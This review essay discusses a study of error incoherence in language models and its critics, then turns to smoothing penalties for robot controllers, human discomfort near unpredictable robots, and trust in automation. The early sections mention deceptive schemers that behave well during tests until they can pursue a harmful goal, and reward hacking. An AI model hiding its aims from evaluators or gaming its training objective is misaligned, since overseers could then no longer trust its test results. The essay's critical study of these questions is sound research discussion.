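The later experiments gave mixed results. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. As models grew, bias shrank at a similar rate whatever the difficulty, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error. In the optimizer experiment, too, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, learning where the lowest point was before they learned to reach it reliably.

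RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's abstract emphasizes the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, when in most experiments size made no difference or reduced incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main settings show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. But one of those is the survey of eleven people's opinions, and the other is the optimizer experiment, which used very small models. The evidence from full-sized language models supports the paper's more modest conclusion that making models larger probably won't be enough to make their errors consistent. It gives little reason to expect smarter models to be more erratic, especially since their total error falls.

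### Does high error incoherence mean less danger?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

RobertM's main objection is that you can't tell how dangerous a model is from the share of its error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error incoherence of almost 1, but it might still work against people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would still be a much better situation, because if the model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would vary between copies and over time.

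The answer is reasonable for harms that require long, coordinated effort, since copies with different goals would get in each other's way. It does not address harms that take a single action. A system that fails at random on one task in a thousand will fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks, and if the task is setting drug doses, those errors can harm patients even though they have no common purpose. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, had already argued in response to the survey that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence. Sohl-Dickstein himself had allowed that a more intelligent system might be less coherent and still more effective.

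The word "incoherence" also confused readers. In ordinary English, it suggests muddled thinking or a lack of goals, but the study measured only whether errors agree across repeated attempts. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this standard. In the discussion under RobertM's critique, one of the study's authors acknowledged the confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The team then revised the paper and the blog post to speak of incoherence in errors. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper. The revised post also drops the sentence "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI".

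Even with a better name, the measure may combine faults that need different repairs. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes an agent that loses track of an instruction it received thousands of words earlier, an agent that never looks for information it needs, and an agent that has all the facts but weighs them badly. The post proposes repeating the forgotten information just before the decision, to see whether the agent then behaves correctly, and giving the agent a way to ask explicitly for more information. It predicts that lost information causes most of the incoherence in long runs. That prediction is still a guess, because nobody had run these tests when the post appeared.

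A system might also hide a wrong aim, which is a harder problem. RobertM says that the paper "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers, systems that behave well until they have a chance to pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would count as biased, because it would consistently cause the same unwanted outcome. That is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but during a test it would behave well apart from ordinary slips, which could give it a high error incoherence. A harmless system that makes occasional mistakes could get the same score.

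Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need a known correct answer to calculate bias, which limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They divide bias into the gap between a model's average behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. But they worry that it would come to dominate where designers choose a poor objective, because variance and the first gap both shrink as models improve. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks in training without doing what its designers wanted. The researchers looked for wrong aims mostly in tasks where training was unlikely to have produced any, so their results can't show that wrong aims are rare elsewhere.

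In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) worries that if regulators respond to the results by checking only whether a system's answers are consistent, they may miss a system whose answers drift steadily away from the facts. Kinne founded a company that develops a method for detecting such drift. The decomposition would count steady drift as bias if someone kept the list of correct answers up to date. Her concern is more serious where no such list exists.

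### Erratic behavior as a cause of accidents

The study better supports the narrower claim that a system can cause accidents without having a wrong aim. Hägele and colleagues point out that variation usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. If a task has 100 steps that must all go right, and each step independently goes right 99% of the time, the task succeeds only about 37% of the time. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes a similar process in agents that use software tools, where random mistakes in choosing tools compound gradually over a run. The paper likens this to Perrow's account of how failures develop through drift. On the Toolathlon benchmark, 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed results over repeated runs, meaning the model could do the task, but not reliably.

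Variation in an agent's actions can also be a warning sign. Across the 8,000 agent runs in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), accuracy was 82–87% on tasks where an agent followed no more than two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% where it followed four or more. Some of that gap must come from task difficulty. But even among easy questions, Gemini was 16.5 percentage points more accurate on the consistent tasks, and GPT-5 was 6.8 points more accurate. Claude showed almost no difference, because it got over 90% of the easy questions right either way. These results support treating variation as a warning sign for some models, but the study also found agents that made the same mistake every time, which repeating a task would not expose.

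Sohl-Dickstein saw an advantage in incoherent failures because developers would notice them at every stage, whereas a system with a consistent hidden aim might seem cooperative until it was too late. This is true of frequent failures, but developers can miss rare ones. For example, if they send each harmful request only once, they may not discover that a model sometimes complies with requests it usually refuses.

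The study cannot settle whether erratic behavior is a harm in itself, because it mostly counts variation only as part of error, which is distance from a target. If an agent fixes a bug differently on each of 30 attempts and its code passes every test each time, it has no error and no variance, so its error incoherence is zero divided by zero. The same is true of the twitching robot arm that never spills. The team did measure one kind of variation without a target, by comparing the content of a model's open-ended answers to safety questions, and found that answers generally differed more when the model reasoned longer. That comparison does not show whether the differences were bad for anyone.

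## Why do robot engineers penalize jerky motion?

Many engineers would train a robot arm not to twitch even if it never spilled anything. They add a penalty for abrupt changes in a controller's commands that applies on every run, including runs that go perfectly. These penalties can look like evidence that engineers consider erratic behavior bad in itself. Whether they are depends on what engineers use them for, and on why controllers are so jerky without them.

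### How controllers learn to oscillate

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries many actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts itself to earn more reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues showed how this can go wrong even in one dimension in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their controller observes the gap between its position and a target, then chooses how far to move. The best choice is to move by exactly the gap.

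Suppose a controller always moves by 1 toward its target, and the target is 0.3 to the right. Its first move lands it 0.7 too far to the right, and its second takes it back to where it started. It will go back and forth forever, at an average distance of 0.5 from the target. A controller that moves exactly the remaining distance would arrive in one step and stay there. The controllers that Mysore and colleagues trained with standard algorithms behaved more like the first one. The team suspects that if a controller learns to oscillate early in training, it rarely stops with further training.

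In that task, oscillating earns less reward, so a better learning algorithm would get rid of it. In other tasks, jerky commands earn the most reward. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a standard result from control theory. In many systems, the benefit of a command *a* between −1 and 1 is *ka*, where *k* depends on the situation. If there is no penalty for large commands, the best choice is 1 whenever *k* is positive and −1 whenever it is negative, even if *k* is only 0.001. When *k* keeps crossing zero, the best command jumps between the extremes, which engineers call bang-bang control.

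Some penalties on effort can prevent this. If the penalty for a command *a* is *a*², the best command is *k*/2 (up to the limits), which changes gradually with *k*. If the penalty is the absolute value of *a*, the best command stays at 0 while *k* is between −1 and 1, then jumps to full power outside that range. Seyde and colleagues also trained controllers that could use only the extreme commands. On most of the simulated benchmark tasks they tried, these controllers did about as well as those with the full range.

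A real machine may be unable to follow jerky commands. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) describes simulated drones whose thrust command drops from maximum to zero from one moment to the next. The simulated drone may keep flying, but a real one can't change thrust that fast and may become unstable.

### Penalizing abrupt commands

Mysore and colleagues proposed a remedy called CAPS, which rewards temporal smoothness (similar actions at successive moments) and spatial smoothness (similar actions in similar states). Jitter is roughly a lack of temporal smoothness, and input sensitivity is roughly a lack of spatial smoothness. The match isn't exact, because a steady turn also changes the command from moment to moment, and two nearly identical states can require different actions if one is just past the edge of a staircase.

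With CAPS, the controller learns to maximize

J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

Here J is the usual objective, based on expected reward. L_T is the distance between the controller's commands in the current state and the next one. L_S is the distance between its commands in the current state and in a slightly altered copy of that state, which the algorithm makes by adding random noise about the size of the expected sensor error. The weights λ_T and λ_S determine how much each penalty counts.

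In the tracking task, the controller that always moves by 1 gives the commands +1 and −1 in its first two steps, so L_T is 2. The controller that moves by the gap gives 0.3 and then 0, so L_T is 0.3. If a sensor error turns a gap of 0.01 into −0.01, the first controller's command flips from +1 to −1, a difference of 2, while the second's changes by only 0.02.

Engineers could instead filter a finished controller's commands, as they often do with conventional controllers. But Mysore and colleagues found that filters behaved unpredictably with neural networks, which had learned to control the machine without one. One filter made a well-trained network lose control entirely, even in the one-dimensional task.

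To compare controllers, the team devised a smoothness score. They break a command signal into waves of different frequencies, multiply each wave's amplitude by its frequency, and add up the results. They then scale the total by 2/(*n* × *f*), where *n* is the number of frequencies and *f* is the sampling rate. Lower scores mean smoother commands. A tremor of size 0.1 at 50 cycles per second counts as much as a swing of size 1 at 5 cycles per second. A fast dodge and a pointless twitch can both raise the score, because it doesn't account for whether a movement was necessary. Scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

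The team tested CAPS on a real quadrotor drone against Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose designers had tried to get smooth flight by adjusting the rewards. With CAPS, the average current fell by almost 80%, from 22.87 to 4.86 amps, and the smoothness score, where lower means smoother, fell by 96%. All ten controllers trained with CAPS were fit to fly, compared with only a handful of Neuroflight's.

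But the smoother drone followed the pilot's commands less accurately. Its rotation speed was off by an average of 9.28 degrees per second, compared with 5.19 for Neuroflight and 5.01 for a conventional hand-tuned controller, which drew 8.07 amps. The team considered the smoother drone accurate enough for real flight. The comparison with Neuroflight doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the team also simplified the rewards.

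### Which changes should count?

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* that CAPS treats a zigzag and a steady turn alike, because it penalizes any change in the command. A steering command that goes from 0 to 10 to 20 changes by 10 twice, and so does one that goes from 0 to 10 and back to 0, so CAPS penalizes both equally.

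Grad-CAPS instead penalizes the difference between successive changes, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by jitter. That difference is 0 for the steady turn and 20 for the zigzag. The method also divides by the net distance moved, so that it treats large and small movements alike. A step of +15 followed by −10 gives 25/5, or 5, while +15 followed by +10 gives 5/25, or 0.2. The much smaller zigzag +3, −2 also scores 5. The actual formula limits how large the penalty can become when the net movement is close to zero.

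On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, CAPS lowered the reward from 13,060 to 10,126, while Grad-CAPS left it nearly unchanged at 13,092. But Grad-CAPS also smoothed the motion much less, reducing the average change between commands by 10%, compared with 39% for CAPS. On a simulated humanoid, Grad-CAPS smoothed the commands almost as much as CAPS and earned more reward than either CAPS or the original controller.

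Engineers can also exempt changes that a task requires from the penalty. In *Positive Safety Margins* (2026), a robot that has to get past pillars is penalized for changes in the size of its commands but not in their direction. This discourages sudden changes of speed while leaving the robot free to steer.

*POISE* (2026) takes a more general approach and compares the size of a change in action with the reward it gains. Many learning methods include a critic, a network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. When the situation changes slightly, the action with the highest estimate may shift. For a single command, the estimated loss from keeping the old action is about ½*Bd*², where *d* is the size of the shift and *B* is how sharply the estimated reward falls off around the best action. If *d* is 1, keeping the old action loses only 0.005 when *B* is 0.01, but 5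 when *B* is 10. A large change that gains almost nothing is a good candidate for erratic behavior if the critic's estimates are right.

The method trains the critic so that keeping the previous action would lower the estimated value only slightly. Across six simulated tasks, it lowered the smoothness score by a factor of 5.9 on average. Reward fell by 11% on one task, rose by 14% on another, and did not clearly change on the other four.

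### One penalty instead of two

Engineers had generally assumed that temporal and spatial smoothness needed separate penalties. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the temporal penalty also has a spatial effect. They define L_T as the average squared difference between the action in one state and the action in the next. L_S is the average squared difference between the actions in two states drawn at random from those that lead to the same next state. (These definitions differ slightly from those in CAPS.) They show that

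L_S ≤ 2L_T

If two actions are both close to a third, they can't be far from each other. For example, suppose two states are equally likely to lead to the same next state. The commands in the two states are 0.2 and 0.6, and the command in the next state is 0.5. The squared differences from 0.5 are 0.09 and 0.01, so their average, L_T, is 0.05. If we draw two of the earlier states at random, half the time we get the same state twice, and the squared difference is 0. The other half of the time we get two different states, and the squared difference is 0.16. The average, L_S, is therefore 0.08, which is below the limit of 0.10.

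The proof uses the same calculation as the kitchen scale example. The average squared distance between the earlier commands and the next one is the variance of the earlier commands plus a squared bias. The squared distance between two random draws from those commands averages twice their variance. L_T is therefore half of L_S plus the squared bias, which can't be negative.

The theorem covers only states that share a next state, and it limits the average difference, not the worst one. Its practical value depends on whether similar states tend to lead to the same next state, which is plausible for a walking robot but not guaranteed. In simulation, the temporal penalty usually made controllers about as insensitive to sensor noise as several methods with a spatial penalty did, though not with one learning algorithm on a lunar-landing task.

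The team's method, CATS, uses only the temporal penalty and increases its weight steadily from zero during training. This lets the controller learn what works before it has to move smoothly. On a simulated four-legged robot, one algorithm earned a reward of 4,251 with the gradual increase, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 3,656 with no penalty.

Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63.2% on average. The reductions ranged from 91.3% on the four-legged robot to about 7% on the lunar lander, both with the same algorithm.

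Ahn and colleagues then moved three controllers from simulation to a real Franka robot arm, which had to reach a target and stay near it for a second. In simulation, all three methods had stayed within 10 cm every time. The average smoothness score was 4.345 for controllers without a penalty but only 0.106 for those with CAPS or CATS. On the real arm, the unpenalized controller succeeded on 3 of 36 targets, CAPS on 18 and CATS on 26.

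This is better evidence for the proxy claim than a simple correlation between smoothness and success. The controllers did equally well by the 10 cm standard, but the jittery one failed far more often when conditions changed. On the real arm, the team saw the jittery controller's oscillations grow until it couldn't stay near the target. However, the team tested only one controller per method on the real arm, and smoothness doesn't explain every difference, since CAPS was slightly smoother than CATS there but succeeded less often. When the task was to put a cube down, the unpenalized controller succeeded 4 times out of 10, CAPS 6 and CATS 5, so jitter mattered much less when the arm didn't have to hold its position.

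### What smoothing costs

Too strong a penalty can make a robot worse at its job. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, tested several controllers on 150 starting layouts of a simulated manipulation task. The original policy had learned by imitating people. Most of the other versions used reinforcement learning, with or without CAPS, to learn corrections to its movements. Yu and colleagues' own method, ZPRL, adjusts a compact internal representation that the policy uses to choose its movements.

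| Controller | Success rate | Average jerk in successful runs (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 37.3% | 10.0 |
| Corrections, no smoothing | 90.7% | 32.3 |
| Corrections, light CAPS | 96.0% | 29.7 |
| Corrections, strong CAPS | 73.3% | 19.2 |
| ZPRL, no smoothing penalty | 98.7% | 19.7 |

Light smoothing improved performance, but a lot of smoothing reduced it. Still, ZPRL succeeded most often and was nearly as smooth as the version with strong CAPS, so good performance doesn't always require jerky movement. Smoothness didn't guarantee success either, since the smoothest policy failed most often.

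Some movements are abrupt. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for an 80-kilogram humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements, including fast turns and high kicks. Removing the penalties on effort and abrupt commands raised the success rate on a difficult test set from 91.8% to 95.3%, but it also multiplied the measured change between successive commands by 2.7, and the team considered the controller unfit for deployment. Their final controller succeeded 94.9% of the time with about 30% less change than the unpenalized one. To achieve this, they trained a specialist controller for fast movements with a penalty like that of Grad-CAPS, which allows large changes as long as they aren't irregular.

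A penalty on changes in a robot's commands also applies to emergency stops. If a child reaches in front of a robot arm moving at full speed, the command has to drop from 1 to 0 at once, and the penalty for that step is the same as for a pointless jump of the same size. But the stop happens once, while jitter adds to the penalty many times a second, so a moderate penalty may suppress jitter without affecting the stop much. A strong penalty might teach the robot to brake too gently, especially if emergencies are rare in training.

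Filtering has a similar drawback in that it greatly weakens a controller's response to disturbances, as *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) notes. One solution is to treat the emergency and its aftermath separately. *REBot* (2025) describes a robot that dodges sudden obstacles and then switches to a recovery policy, which is trained with a penalty on abrupt changes in action so that the robot settles smoothly. Smoothness doesn't always conflict with quick reactions, though. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) reports that a four-legged robot with smooth, energy-efficient motion coped well with sudden changes in its target speed.

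### Jitter in robots that follow instructions

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually learn from human demonstrations, so their jerkiness doesn't come from a reward. Zhan and colleagues showed that much of it comes from switching between short plans that don't fit together.

One way to reduce the mismatch between consecutive plans is to blend the end of one into the start of the next. In *ChunkFlow* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), blending only while the robot was running reduced the mismatch between π0.5's plans by about 30%, but its success rate on a set of long tasks fell from 92.6% to 83.7%. The paper's own method, which also penalizes mismatched plans during training, halved the mismatch and succeeded on 93.4% of attempts. Unlike blending, training can teach the model to make plans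 that agree.

Some jitter comes from the timing of commands rather than from the model. In *JitterVLA*, Ogunwoye, Seyidov and colleagues (2026) replayed identical commands to a simple simulated machine and varied only when they arrived. A constant delay of 400 milliseconds made almost no difference, with jerk of 533 m/s³ compared with 535 with no delay. When the delay varied by about 200 milliseconds, the jerk rose to 623. A steady model can therefore produce unsteady motion if its commands arrive at irregular times, and no penalty on the model's output would reveal the problem.

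When the team replayed human arm movements with an average delay of 200 milliseconds, moving gradually between commands reduced jerk by 83% but increased the average distance from the intended path from 9.9 to 11.9 cm. On a real arm, it reduced jerk by only 3% to 14%. The team did not measure safety or comfort, so we can't tell from the results whether the change would have helped anyone nearby.

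### What the penalties are for

Temporal and spatial penalties don't depend on how a run ends. CAPS, for example, adds the same penalty for the same jump in the command whether the drone lands safely or crashes. Jiang and colleagues rejected a controller because its commands were too abrupt, even though it succeeded more often. Someone who thinks erratic behavior is a safety problem in itself might say that engineers already treat erratic motion as bad regardless of its results.

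Mysore and colleagues link jerky motion to poor control, high power consumption, overheating, wear and broken hardware. Ahn and colleagues give a similar list. Lee and colleagues add that unpredictable behavior in a robot arm or self-driving car is likely to be dangerous. For robots that execute short plans, *LiPo* (2025) warns that discontinuities can damage hardware, and *Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (2026) says that vibration slows the work and can speed up mechanical fatigue.

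Jerky motion can cause wear, heat and wasted energy even when the task succeeds, which supports the causal claim. The worry about moving from simulation to a real machine supports the proxy claim, because jitter that does no damage in simulation may be a sign that the controller will fail on hardware.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Mysore and colleagues measured the current their drone used, and Ahn and colleagues measured success on a real arm. Researchers often mention wear, but neither team measured how long parts lasted. Most researchers in this area treat a lower smoothness score as progress without checking how much wear or heat it prevents. They probably use the score as an easily measured stand-in for effects that would take months to measure, rather than valuing smoothness for its own sake.

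A penalty can apply regardless of outcomes and still exist to prevent bad ones, like the rule that a customer-service agent must verify every caller's identity. We can check whether this is true of the penalty on jerky motion by looking at simulation, where motors don't wear out and electricity is free. Seyde and colleagues reported the success of simulated controllers that used only extreme commands as an interesting result. They warned about energy and maintenance on real robots, not about any harm in the simulated motion itself.

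One reason unrelated to hardware is that jitter makes motion look worse. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies* lists this separately from failure on real robots. It comes closer to the claim that erratic behavior is intrinsically a safety problem, because it treats jitter as a defect in the motion itself. But a defect can be harmless, as in a badly drawn circle, and if ugly motion matters because people dislike watching it, the objection is to its effect on them.

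## Is unpredictable behavior distressing in itself?

An erratic machine may distress the people around it even if it never touches them. Robotics researchers use the term "perceived safety" for how much danger people feel they are in near a robot and how comfortable they are. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021) surveyed 114 papers on the subject in *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*. They warn that continual stress from working with a robot that feels unsafe can damage people's health, though the damage is harder to detect than an injury from a collision.

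### Jerky motion and unpredictable motion

People might mind jerky motion but not unpredictable motion, or the reverse. A robot arm that flicks its wrist left and right twice a second is jerky, but anyone who watches it for a few seconds can predict the next flick. A delivery cart can glide smoothly and still be unpredictable to a pedestrian, because it may turn either way at every corner.

Hirose et al. (2020), in *Integrated jerk as an indicator of affinity for artificial agent kinematics*, came close to testing jerkiness alone. They animated a robotic hand closing its finger and thumb in nine ways, from the smoothest possible movement to a very shaky one. Twenty-two people compared the clips two at a time and chose the one that looked more natural. The clips played in a loop, so viewers could soon learn when each shake would come, but they still tended to choose the smoother movement.

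However, the most popular clip had about two and a half times as much jerk as the smoothest one, roughly the amount the team had measured in real human fingers. The difference in popularity between those two clips was too small to be conclusive, but nine other people who watched in virtual reality showed a stronger preference for slight jerkiness. The experiment suggests that people notice jerkiness even when they can foresee it. It doesn't show that jerkiness distresses them, since someone can find a movement unnatural without being bothered by it.

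Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios*, varied how predictably a robot arm moved near people. Participants sat at a table and slid a stylus to a line about 15 cm away, in time with a series of beeps, while the arm moved a padded stick back and forth beside them. In the regular pattern, the stick came right up to the participant's normal path every time. In the other two patterns, it often stopped short by varying amounts, 13 mm on average in one and 26 mm in the other. The arm's top speed and overall range were the same in all three patterns.

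The team compared four explanations for the discomfort. If people dislike a robot for being close, or for moving fast on average, the regular pattern should be the worst, because the stick came closest and spent the most time at top speed in that pattern. If the range of movement matters, all three patterns should be equally uncomfortable. The most variable pattern should be the worst only if people dislike being unsure how close the robot will come.

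The team measured discomfort by how far people's hands veered away from the robot. The 18 people in the analysis veered an average of 41 mm for the regular pattern, 53 mm for the variable one and 60 mm for the most variable. Only the uncertainty explanation predicts this order, but the only statistically significant difference was between the regular and most variable patterns.

The experiment is better evidence that unpredictable motion makes people cautious than that it upsets them. Someone who can't tell how close a stick will come has good reason to veer away even when calm, just as a driver leaves more room for a wobbling cyclist. Participants' ratings of their anxiety, happiness and sense of control did not differ significantly between the patterns, though anxiety tended to be lower with the regular one. Muscle activity and pulse showed no clear trend either. Greater veering was associated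 with greater reported anxiety, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

### Do people get used to it?

Matsubara, Tamura and colleagues found clearer signs of distress in a virtual-reality experiment, *Subjective Emotions and Physiological Responses During Collision Avoidance with a Virtual Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026). According to Toyohashi University of Technology's press release, *自律移動型ロボットの予測できない動きはヒトの不快感を高める* (2026), participants walked to a destination while avoiding a robot that came toward them. They rated how unpleasant the encounter felt and how aroused they were, and the team measured skin conductance on their palms, which rises when people sweat from arousal.

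When the robot always moved in a straight line, people became calmer with repetition, and it made no difference whether it came from the front, left or right. The team then made the robot less predictable, so that it might drive straight past, stay still, or stop suddenly and set off again. People found the stop-and-go motion more unpleasant than the other two behaviors, and their arousal and skin conductance were higher. They also didn't become calmer as the trials went on.

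Matsubara and colleagues suspect that the irregular trials changed how people saw the regular ones. This is plausible, because someone who has seen the robot stop without warning can't be sure that it will keep going next time. But when the robot stops, people who planned a path around a moving robot also have to plan a new one. The team could have added a robot that always stopped at the same spot to test whether people mind the stop itself or not knowing if it will happen. The press release reports that the differences were statistically significant but doesn't give their size.

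Other studies make it less clear that unpredictability is what stops people from getting used to a robot. In the experiment by Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues, people veered away just as far at the end of each session as after the first ten movements, even when the robot was perfectly regular. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) found that people's comfort usually changed little from one interaction to the next, whatever the robot's motion. The paper takes this as a sign of gradual habituation, but unchanged comfort is weak evidence for that. Comfort depended most on how much the robot's working space overlapped with the person's.

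Robots can cause stress even when they behave normally. Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, found that people were more stressed when they met four-legged robots than at baseline, and more stressed by several robots than by one. A study of erratic robots therefore needs to compare them with robots that behave normally, not just with a condition where no robot is present.

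People can react very mildly to a well-behaved robot. Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026), in *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, had 56 people load boxes onto a virtual warehouse robot. Fear and surprise were highest when the robot took a curved route at its fastest speed, but they averaged only 1.3 and 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. Surprise faded over the 18 trials, while fear stayed near the bottom of the scale.

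### A robot that surprised people without upsetting them

In *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022) expected unpredictable behavior to make people feel less safe. They had 27 people, most of whom had never seen a real robot, play a quiz with Pepper, a friendly-looking, 120 cm tall humanoid. Partway through, Pepper announced an error and went to sleep. Thirty seconds later, it woke up and rolled to within about 60 cm of the participant while making an alarming sound. It opened and closed its hands twice, then asked the next question as if nothing had happened. Later it turned its head for no reason.

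When Pepper behaved oddly, the average rating for perceived safety fell only from 3.70 to 3.54 out of 5, and comfort fell from 5.02 to 4.55 out of 7. Neither change was statistically significant, although people trusted the robot less. They felt much less safe, with an average rating of 2.90, when its speech recognition failed and it marked obviously correct answers wrong. The rating was almost as low, at 2.97, when Pepper stood close to participants, gave them arithmetic problems and demanded an answer every 1.5 seconds. People disliked those demands more than the odd behavior, even though they could easily foresee them.

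The researchers point out that the odd behavior was brief and barely interfered with the quiz, so the result may not hold for surprises that disrupt a task. Some participants may also have minded the behavior even though the averages don't show it. After the odd behavior, the ten men rated their safety at 4.01 and the women at 3.26, a significant difference that did not appear in the ordinary part of the quiz. With 27 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a small effect.

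### Uncertainty as a source of stress

Psychologists have tested the effect of uncertainty more directly, using electric shocks. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 45 people. On each of 320 trials, participants saw one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. Every snake came with a painful shock to the hand, whatever the participant had guessed. The odds of a snake under each rock changed every 26 to 38 trials, so participants had to keep learning them.

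From each person's guesses, the team estimated the probability *p* that the person gave to a shock on the next trial. They measured uncertainty as

*p*(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is 0.25 when a shock seems 50% likely, 0.09 when it seems 10% or 90% likely, and zero when the person is sure either way. Reported stress, pupil size and skin conductance all rose with uncertainty. This supports the popular summary that a 50% chance of a shock is more stressful than a certain one, though people also reported more stress after receiving more shocks.

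The team distinguished uncertainty about the next outcome from uncertainty about the odds and about how often the odds changed. The first kind best predicted reported stress. An erratic machine may therefore be stressful even when its odds are known. Knowing that a robot swerves toward people on half of its trips may help a manager plan but do little to calm someone standing in its way.

Not every experiment finds the same pattern. In *Sensitivity towards Fear of Electric Shock in Passive Threat Situations*, skin conductance rose steadily with the probability of a shock instead of peaking in the middle. This may be because participants faced the threat passively, while those in the snake experiment had to learn and predict. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* reports stronger bodily responses to an uncertain drop than to a standard stress test with cold water, but the two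 differ in many ways besides uncertainty.

In all these experiments, people were uncertain about something unpleasant. Uncertainty about harmless things can be enjoyable, as in a card game or a detective novel. Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues likewise expected discomfort only when a robot was close enough to hit someone. Unpredictability may therefore distress people mainly by making a perceived threat feel worse, which could explain why they tolerate strange behavior from a small, friendly robot.

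### Chatbots that change their manner

There is little comparable evidence about chatbots. Bing Chat's turn to hostility is the best-known example, but hostile messages would probably upset people even if the chatbot had been hostile from the start. We can't separate the effect of the change from the effect of the hostility using an anecdote like this.

The quiz with Pepper provides some indirect evidence. In one part, the robot stopped saying only "correct" or "wrong" and began to belittle people's answers, whether they were right or not. Average comfort fell significantly, from 5.02 to 3.99 out of 7, which was a bigger drop than the odd movements caused. But Akalin and colleagues had no group that heard the belittling remarks from the beginning, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the change from the effect of the remarks either.

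A better experiment could compare two chatbots that give the same information and are curt in half of their replies. One would always be curt about spelling and warm about everything else, while the other would switch at random. If users found the random one more upsetting, its unpredictability would be the likely cause. People who use a chatbot for company have more to fear from a cold reply than people who use it to convert units, so the effect might be larger for them.

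### Distress without an accident

Distress supports the causal claim even if no accident happens, but it can also lead to accidents. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) treats people's involuntary movements in response to a robot as a hazard, since a startled person may move the wrong way. A researcher testing whether distress matters by itself should exclude those accidents.

It is hard to say how much distress erratic machines cause outside the laboratory. The session with the most variable arm movements lasted about two and a half minutes, and Pepper's odd behavior was over within four. Many of the participants were students, and nobody followed workers for weeks to see whether stress built up or went away. Virtual reality may understate fear, because people know that a virtual robot can't hurt them, but an experiment with a real robot can also miss an effect. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety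 Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) had ten young men walk toward a real robot that used four different steering methods. Some thought the robot moved more smoothly when it predicted where they would walk, but the ratings did not differ significantly, and a group of ten could reveal only a large effect.

Better evidence of distress would strengthen the causal claim but not the intrinsic claim, because distress is an effect. Distress also depends on what people can foresee, not only on what the machine does. Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues note that even a robot that moves in a regular pattern may make people uncomfortable in a dark room or behind their backs, where its movements are hard to see. A robot that moves irregularly may be less stressful if it signals its next move. Haney and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people felt safer around robots that communicated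 their intentions.

In the shock experiment, people whose stress followed uncertainty more closely also predicted the snakes better, so the stress may help people learn about a threat they can't yet foresee. That would explain why people recoil from erratic motion without assuming that the motion is bad in itself. It is a simpler explanation than the one a defender of the intrinsic claim might give, which is that people recoil because they sense something is wrong with the motion.

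Suppose engineers add a screen that shows each twitch of the arm a few seconds in advance, and the people nearby relax. The arm still moves exactly as it did before. If its twitching was a harm in itself, that harm remains, so the people's earlier distress was not evidence of it.

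## Does inconsistency make people trust machines too little, or more wisely?

People who see a machine behave erratically may stop using it or start checking its work, even if the behavior doesn't upset them. Either reaction can be sensible or mistaken, depending on how well the machine works.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what people do, such as leaving the autopilot on, and it does not always match their trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may doubt it but use it anyway because they doubt themselves more.

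Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, where people rely on a machine when they shouldn't. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

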